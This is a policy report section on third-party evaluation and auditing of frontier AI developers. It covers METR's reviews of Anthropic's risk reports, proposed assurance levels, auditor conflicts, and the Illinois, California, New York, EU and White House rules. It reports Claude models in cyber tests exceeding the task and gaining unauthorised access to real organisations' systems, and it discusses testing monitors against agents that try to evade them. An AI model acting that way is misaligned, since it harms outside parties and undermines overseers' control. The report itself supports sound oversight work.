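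This omission is weak evidence that the government has dropped them, because the statement was about security and the roadmap was mainly about growing an industry. Both documents address the concern that people should not have to take a developer's word that its systems are safe. In the roadmap, the government hoped that private assurers would do much of the checking, whereas the October statement relies on experts inside government.

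The NPL centre looks the most secure part of the plan. Its contract runs until 2030, and its launch programme listed a video address by Narayan and a speech by Catherine Page, an official who leads on AI adoption and AI sector growth in the new business department. Page's role suggests that assurance policy may have moved to that department with the rest of the work on AI adoption. The consortium is less secure, because its initial term runs only until about June 2027 and the government has not said publicly whether it will support the profession after that.

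## Outside assessment of the frontier AI developers

A small group of non-profit organisations and government institutes does most of the outside assessment of frontier AI developers, and commercial firms have recently begun to join them. None of the main credentials in AI governance and audit prepares people for this work. Several laws and pledges now call for outside audits, but the developers still largely decide who assesses them and what to show the assessors.

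### The evaluators and who pays them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as a project of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent at the end of 2023. It lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy staff.

Donations pay for most of METR's work. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A technical assistance contract with the European AI Office brings in a small part of its income. METR has taken no money from AI companies, but they give it many free tokens, the units they use to measure and charge for model use.

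METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, according to METR's *Why donate?*. This is stricter than its earlier policy. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once said METR was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

METR's budget seems to be growing quickly. *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*, a profile on the charity-rating website GiveRadar, lists METR's annual revenue as $14 million for an unspecified year. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. The figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay out a commitment over several years.

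Among the more specialised private evaluators, Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them, and SecureBio works on biological risks. Redwood Research, another safety group, lent an employee to METR in 2026 for a joint test of OpenAI's monitoring. Epoch AI measures progress in AI but does not conduct audits. It also relies on donations, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in October 2026 from a single donor, Coefficient Giving. Accenture, which has begun to evaluate Anthropic, is a commercial consultancy that also helps companies adopt AI, so it could face the same conflicts between advice and assessment as the Big Four.

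The UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies funded by taxpayers. Neither has developers as customers, but both need developers' cooperation to test a model before its release. The AISI also partners with METR and funds it, so agreement between them about a model would be slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected evaluators.

### Testing a model and auditing its developer

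In a typical test of a model's cyber capabilities, the evaluator asks the model to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. Evaluators also test a model's tendency to do things nobody asked for, such as mislead its user.

A compliance audit checks whether a developer has kept its own commitments. For example, a developer might commit to testing every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks before its own staff use it, and to adding safeguards to any model that scores above a threshold. An auditor would find out when staff first used the model, when the tests ended, what the model scored, who approved its use and whether the safeguards were on. A developer could pass this audit with a very dangerous model, or fail it with a harmless one by skipping the tests.

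The AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that protect Anthropic's general releases, because it wanted to measure what the model could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, but has since changed that practice. The incident is useful evidence about how the model behaves, but it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic followed its framework.

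Outside testing can also do harm. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four earlier incidents, all during evaluations built by one outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

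Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that outside evaluators mostly tested technical systems and seldom looked at how a company manages risk. Most had only the access of an ordinary user. Developers sometimes mentioned outside evaluators in their reports without naming them, and the contracts were usually confidential. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated the system without giving outsiders a chance to reassess it.

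In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that each company provided access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. A company could leave without METR announcing it, so the published results could favour companies that were comfortable with what METR found. In October, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

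### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. The second, from August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers February to July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a security specialist.

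Anthropic makes eight claims in the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026). The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Several others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned, and two concern whether Anthropic's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models were misaligned. The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model is low. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which is a strange form of first-party assurance because the assessment was about whether Claude could be trusted.

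Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the report's evidence supported its conclusion, but they could not independently find evidence that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments without altering any conclusion.

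METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would prevent one. The agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because developers are working hard to make models more capable. Anthropic lists the possibility of a sudden change in capabilities among the limitations of its assessment.

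METR could not establish that the models were aligned. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

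Reading a report closely can still expose mistakes. In May, METR (2026) published a review of how Anthropic's previous report dealt with AI that automates research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

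### What closer access changed

On 15 October 2026, five days before METR published its misalignment review, Anthropic announced new terms for its evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access it now gives a METR team as "employee-like". According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company supplies their equipment and workspace and can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

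Two METR assessments from 5 November show what an evaluator can do with extensive access. For one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This comes closer to a compliance audit, because it compares the facts with a threshold the developer set for itself. Anthropic had updated that threshold since its previous risk report, so an auditor would need to establish which version applied when.

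The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

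METR saw little evidence for the October review, though readers could follow nearly all of its reasoning. In November it had seen far more, but readers had to take much more on trust. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. An outsider cannot tell whether another expert would have interpreted the same evidence differently. The obvious remedy is for Anthropic to show it to a second evaluator. Anthropic could do this, since it already works with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

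Giving METR close access also helped Anthropic find an incident that its own search had missed, a benefit it may not have planned. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for cases in which Claude reached the internet, and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

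Access to several developers' secrets would also make an evaluator a more attractive target for attackers, so protecting the evaluator is part of the cost of an audit. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, and has increased its spending on security.

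The arrangement would also be hard to extend to other developers. If all six people at Anthropic come from METR's listed technical staff, one developer takes up about a quarter of that staff. Placing six people at each of the twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks would require 72 people, nearly three times METR's listed technical staff.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small for the job and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weak on authority, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR can publish a warning, but it cannot make Anthropic act on it, and it keeps its access only as long as Anthropic allows.

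Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant normally cannot audit someone they have lived with or dated. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but accountants' rules would often require more than disclosure.

METR's record suggests that these ties have not silenced it. It publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and October and suggested in November that the company may have crossed a threshold. But it agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in all three cases, as an honest evaluator would if the risk really was low. These reviews have not yet included the harder case, in which METR concludes that a model is too dangerous and its developer disagrees.

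### The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues defined frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a frontier developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep and secure access to non-public information, so an outside group that tests only a public chatbot is not auditing under this definition.

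The definition covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It excludes models whose weights anyone can download, because these pose different problems of access and control. A strong open model could cause some of the same harm, but no such audit would cover it.

Auditors would look at four categories of risk:

- **Intentional misuse**, such as using a model for cyberattacks, fraud or work on biological weapons.
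- **Unintended behaviour**, from an agent that deletes critical files to a system that resists human control.
- **Information security**, including theft of model weights or customers' data and sabotage of the systems themselves.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, psychosis that AI helps to cause, and encouragement of self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues checked the list against the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. It covered all except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. The list leaves out slower effects on society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise. They judge that developers' own safety policies fully cover information security but only partially cover the other three categories. An auditor who checked only whether a company had followed its policy could therefore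 miss some of the risks on the list.

The audit would cover the whole organisation, including models that only the developer's staff use. The auditors might see training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power and minutes of its safety decisions, and they could interview staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditors would list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true, for instance because the company had released a new model.

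Audits would vary in depth, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers can have in each result.

| Level | Access and method | Confidence | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information; the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides | Limited, and mostly about a particular system | The peak of current practice; proposed as the baseline for frontier AI |
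| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Higher, and about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes less for granted and verifies more claims directly | Higher again, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The deepest access and the most direct verification | Enough to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

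If a developer claims, for example, to monitor everything its internal agents do, an auditor at the first level might read the company's description of the monitoring and ask questions about it. At the second level, the auditor could inspect logs and interview the people who respond to alerts. A company determined to deceive the auditor could still falsify logs or run some agents on computers the auditor never sees. At the highest level, the auditor would have to rule out such deception, perhaps by accounting for all of the company's computing power, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably at an acceptable cost.

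Brundage and colleagues count METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest AAL-1 audits. Anthropic supplied the redacted and unredacted drafts and other material for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The October 2026 review, which used only the internal report, would rank no higher than AAL-1. METR's November work looks closer to AAL-2 because of the amount of unpublished data involved, although it covered only one type of risk, not the whole company.

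The proposal would have private organisations do most of the auditing, while governments set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. It argues that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to adapt as quickly as the industry changes. It also favours keeping rule-making and inspection in separate institutions. But some of its 48 authors would benefit from this arrangement. Three work for METR, two for Apollo Research, two for AIUC and one for UL Solutions, a product testing and certification company. METR takes no money from developers and would gain influence more than sales. AIUC and UL Solutions are businesses that sell assessments, and the proposal cites AIUC's standard as an example of how insurers could reward audited models.

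According to the paper, being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim. Most of the authors come from universities and research groups that do not sell audits, and the criticism of current practice is persuasive on its merits. Commercial interests matter more for the recommendations that would create demand for audits, such as requiring frontier audits in government procurement.

### When the assessed company pays

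In most industries the company under audit pays the auditor, which can work if the auditor has many clients. An accounting firm with 1,000 clients of similar size loses 0.1% of its income if one leaves. A firm that audited a third of the twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks would have four clients, each providing an average of 25% of its income. A partner deciding whether to fail one of them would know how much income the firm could lose. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop their frauds, as warnings about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

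Taking no fee only partly removes METR's dependence on developers. METR needs models to test and information to review, and a developer that disliked its findings could stop providing both. Free tokens are also a payment in kind, although METR can't spend them on salaries. If METR bought tokens at the market price instead, its donors' money would go to the companies it assesses.

Donors may have preferences too. People who fund research on catastrophic AI risks presumably think those risks are serious, so an evaluator that repeatedly found little to worry about might struggle to raise money. This would bias it towards reporting danger, the opposite of the bias a client would create. Having many donors, as METR does, helps, but an organisation that relied on one foundation would still depend on a single dominant funder.

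Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers. They also propose standard terms of engagement, to stop a company from approaching several auditors and choosing the most lenient, and a cooling-off period for people who move between a developer and an auditor in either direction. They call for urgent exploration of new ways of paying for audits.

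Disclosure is the easiest of these options, but readers must still judge how much a conflict of interest has affected the result. Standard terms would be harder to agree on, and could cause problems if they fixed the scope of audits before anyone knew which tests worked.

A cooling-off period would reduce the number of available auditors in an already small field. The people who best understand how a developer trains its models are often those who have just left it, and after two years much of what they know will be out of date. The rule would also make auditing a less attractive career if it prevented people from returning to industry. Barnes already describes recruitment as the main limit on METR's work, and says that funding and the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies make it harder. A shorter period, or one that applied only to the former employer, would exclude fewer candidates and still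 prevent the worst conflicts of interest.

A levy on developers could fund audits. Each developer would pay into a common fund in proportion to its size, and an independent body would choose the auditor and set the fee. The companies would still pay, but none could reward or punish its own auditor. The levy would need legal force, because a voluntary one would probably lose the developers that most needed an audit. The body in charge of the fund would also have to resist pressure from the whole industry at once. Governments could pay instead, but a minister who wants to attract AI investment might cut the budget of an auditor whose findings are unwelcome. Insurers could also pay, and would have a direct interest in accurate results, but few can yet price these risks.

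Audits would cost money even under a good payment system, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rises with the level of assurance. If only careful developers paid for audits, they would be at a disadvantage against competitors that did not, and the public would remain exposed to risks from the least careful companies.

### Who would oversee the auditors

The paper also calls for a body to check the auditors' work, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the non-profit that supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The new body would write standards for government approval and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A separate accreditation programme would certify auditors at several tiers and in particular specialities, so that a group qualified to test for biological risks would not automatically be qualified to inspect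 a company's cyber security.

Such a body could catch poor work by auditors who have no conflicts of interest, a problem that disclosure and payment rules don't address. Readers of METR's November assessment, for example, cannot see the redacted evidence, but an inspector could examine it and judge whether METR's conclusions followed from it. Developers would have to give one more organisation access to their secrets.

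The inspectors would need skills much like the auditors' and would compete with both auditors and developers for staff. They would also need standards to enforce, which are hard to set while no methods exist for the two highest assurance levels. Early standards would probably describe what METR and a few others already do. That would be a reasonable start, but it could make accreditation harder to win for a newcomer with a better method.

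The paper suggests that, until the body exists, AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent studies of the number and quality of audits. The studies would be cheap and could begin at once, though AI companies should not be the main funders.

The body would also find it difficult to use its strongest penalty, withdrawing an auditor's accreditation. If only two or three organisations could carry out a serious audit of a frontier developer, removing one might leave several companies without an auditor for months. Financial regulators face a similar problem with the Big Four accounting firms, and frontier auditing would start with fewer firms. Brundage and colleagues therefore consider rapidly increasing the number of capable auditors one of the most urgent tasks.

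## Laws and pledges that call for audits of frontier developers

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It is the first American state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks but don't require outside checks. The EU's code of practice asks for outside tests of models. Six developers have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026.

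| | Who is covered | Outside assessment | What others see | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Annual audit of compliance, from 2028 | Public summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 53 | Same thresholds | None required | Public framework and reports on new models | Up to $1 million per violation |
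| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | None required | Public framework and reports on new models | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Tests of new models, with exceptions | Full reports to the EU's AI Office, some public summaries | None in the code; fines under the EU AI Act |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | An auditor or evaluator checks whether controls work | Reports to a board committee | None |

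### Whom the Illinois law covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with an equally large model and $100 million in revenue would have to publish basic information about the model but would not need an audit. A bank that rents a model to run its customer service agent would not be covered.

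The law can apply to a company based outside Illinois. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* explains that it applies even if only part of the development, deployment or operation takes place in the state.

The Illinois law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes biased hiring decisions and emotional dependence on chatbots, so the audit is narrower than the one Brundage and colleagues propose.

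### How a company's own framework becomes the audit criterion

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally.

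The same section of the law requires an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". One of those requirements is that the company comply with its own framework, though the audit clause does not mention the framework. The auditor therefore has to test mainly whether the company followed that document. Freeman Mathis & Gary read the audit the same way. The penalty clause supports this reading by listing a developer's failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" as a violation.

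Suppose one developer's framework promises to test whether each new model could help someone build biological weapons before any employee uses it. A competitor's framework promises such tests "when appropriate". Both companies give their staff a new model on 1 March and test it on 20 March. An auditor would have to report that the first company broke its framework, while the second probably complied, although both did the same thing. A company that expects an audit therefore has a reason to make vaguer promises.

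The law does little to limit this. An auditor could object if a framework left out one of the ten subjects, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. A company can also change its framework during the year if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Presumably the auditor would apply the old version up to the date of the change and the new one after it.

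Checking those justifications could be one of the more useful parts of the audit, because Zhu found that developers' accounts of their revisions often leave out material changes. The section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the company follows its framework, so the auditor should compare the company's public claims with its records.

Because the audits use each company's own framework, Illinois can start them without first agreeing on what level of risk is acceptable. The EU, by contrast, had to postpone its rules for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards were late. The Illinois audits will give developers' promises more force, but they cannot show that the promises are good enough.

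The audit does not cover some of the law's duties because they are in different sections. The most important of these is the duty to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. A company could miss that deadline and still receive a clean audit report. An auditor might discover the failure anyway, because the framework must describe how the company responds to incidents, but the audit clause does not require anyone to look for it.

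### The Illinois auditor's work and report

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

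The auditor must state in the report whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have enough authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists everyone who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they saw.

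The terms "substantially" and "material" leave much to the auditor's judgement. If a company promised to test 40 model versions before internal use and tested 38, one auditor might call that substantial compliance, while another might consider the two omissions material because one of the untested versions was the company's most capable model. The law gives no guidance on this, so early reports by different auditors may be hard to compare.

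The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cyber security, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. These provisions would give readers more information than UiPath's or KPMG's announcement of an AIUC-1 certificate did.

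The law is less clear about how much of the report the state will see. It gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access to the report "with redactions", but a later clause exempts unredacted reports they hold from freedom of information requests, which implies that they may sometimes receive them. If they normally receive only the redacted version, they will find it hard to judge whether a redaction was justified.

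The first reports under the Illinois law may also take a while to appear. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits do not start until a year later, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes. The law then requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The duty to follow a framework starts on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, so an auditor who started work in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to examine. Waiting until the end of the year would produce a better audit, but the public might not see a report until 2029.

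### What happens when a developer fails

A bad audit report leads to a fine only if the attorney general sues for one, and private individuals cannot sue under the law. But failing to follow the framework is a violation, so an auditor who describes a material deviation gives the attorney general much of the evidence for a case. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the share would be much smaller for the biggest developers. The law does not let the state take a model off the market because of an audit's findings.

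Damage to a developer's reputation may matter more than the fine, especially if customers or insurers read the report. This risk also gives the developer a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. Although the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result, it can hire a different auditor the following year. The law sets no penalty for a careless auditor and creates no body to inspect auditors' work.

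### California and New York

Illinois modeled its law on California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the laws share a template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. Illinois requires an outside audit, while California and New York do not, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies this as the notable difference. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from disclosure to independent verification.

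SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to state in its report on each new model to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside assessors could comply by saying so.

Like Illinois, California holds developers to their own frameworks, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the attorney general receives no auditor's report, and so has to rely on whistleblowers, incident reports and the companies' own statements to detect violations. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required annual audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

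Most developers will probably write one framework for Illinois, California and New York. If a published Illinois audit found that a company ignored its framework in 2028, officials in California and New York could also use that finding.

### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. The Act does not require an outside evaluator. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the Act.

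Signatories to the code's safety and security chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the full process, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call, and could not appoint one. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

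The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but it also weakens the commitment, because a company that offers little money, poor access or an impossible deadline may attract no suitable applicants. Illinois law has no such exception, so a developer that cannot find a competent auditor would be breaking it.

The EU's outside evaluators also do a different job, because they test models and do not check whether the company kept its commitments. Signatories to the code must regularly review whether they are following their own frameworks, but they can do this themselves. A developer that operates in both the EU and Illinois will therefore need two kinds of outside assessment, and an evaluator's report on a model will give the Illinois auditor only part of the information it needs.

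OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with the Act, but it can try to show compliance in another way, possibly without outside tests. Fines under the Act are much larger than in Illinois and can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

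### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. All six have frontier safety frameworks, and they make up about half of the companies that do. Those that have frameworks but did not sign include Microsoft and Amazon.

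The signatories agreed to four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

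This audit assesses whether the controls work, which is potentially a more demanding test than whether the developer followed its framework. If a developer promised to monitor its internal agents and did so with software that missed half of their misbehaviour, it could pass a compliance audit but should fail this one. However, the developer still chooses the controls.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers very different services. One company could ask an accounting firm to confirm that its internal team reviewed every alert over a three-month period. Another could invite METR to spend three weeks trying to get past its monitoring, as Anthropic did in March 2026. Both would have kept the promise, but only the second would learn much about how well its monitoring works against an agent trying to evade it.

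The board committee is a sensible addition because it lets the auditor report bad news to someone other than the managers responsible for the controls. It will probably work better at some companies than others. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so even the independent directors depend on him for their seats.

The pledge has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also treats it as a continuation of self-regulation, and Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

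The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced some in early December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee. The auditor has no deadline for finishing.

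This order is awkward because the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards. An auditor could help write the standards in January, but it would then be assessing its own advice.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, the firm that audited UiPath, and acknowledges that it sells this kind of work. Desai proposes remedies that include minimum qualifications, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. These would all suit a firm that already has accreditations. Desai also praises the joint AICPA and AIUC certification, which could bring Schellman more work.

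The objection is still a good one. New York City's bias audits were uneven in quality, even though the city at least had a rule on auditors' independence.

### What a federal law could change

The Accord's signatories accept that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. The Illinois legislature has planned for a federal law of that kind by letting the state's emergency management agency designate federal rules that are substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones. A developer that follows the designated rules then counts as complying with Illinois law too. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting. This requirement is wider than Illinois's own audit clause, which leaves out the duty to report incidents. The Accord would be very unlikely to qualify, since it has no comparable rules on incident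 reporting and nobody can enforce it.

Congress could also override the state laws altogether. An early attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal duty to publish frameworks, the first legal requirement for a frontier audit could disappear before anyone had completed one. A firm deciding in 2027 whether to hire ten specialists for the Illinois work has to allow for that possibility, but if it waits, there will be fewer competent auditors when the audit requirement takes effect.

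### Who could do the Illinois audits

Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and few organisations meet both requirements.

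Accountants know how to check a company's records and when the evidence is strong enough for a signed conclusion, and they answer to a professional body. Most lack the knowledge to judge a test of a dangerous capability. Technical evaluators have that knowledge, but they generally have less experience with internal controls, and no professional body reviews their work. Desai makes a similar distinction and adds that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

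A developer might promise not to let its staff use a new model until tests show that it cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. An accountant who found every date and approval in order might report that the company had complied. An evaluator might notice that the testers had asked each question only once and given up when the model refused, so the low score was weak evidence that it could not help. But the evaluator might accept the company's list of models without checking whether it left out one that nobody had tested.

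Auditors and technical experts can work as a joint team, because the law lets an auditor bring in experts under contract and applies the test of competence to the organisation, not to each person. The audits are therefore possible even though the profession does not exist. A more serious problem is that the law gives nobody the job of approving auditors. The developer decides whether a firm is competent, and the attorney general could challenge that choice only afterwards, by arguing that the audit did not meet the law's requirements.

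The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" is ambiguous. In American accounting, it normally refers to the rules for auditing financial statements, whereas accountants check compliance with other requirements under the attestation standards. If a court adopted the accounting meaning, a research group such as METR might struggle to qualify without an accounting firm as a partner. A looser reading would let METR qualify but make it less clear what standard any auditor's work must meet.

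The ban on financial interests may be harder for the large accounting firms to meet. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to all its staff. The law does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a reselling agreement counts or only a shareholding does. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it should meet the requirement easily. Its staff's social ties to developers would not disqualify it, because the law bars only financial interests. The audit report would still have to disclose any personal conflicts of interest.

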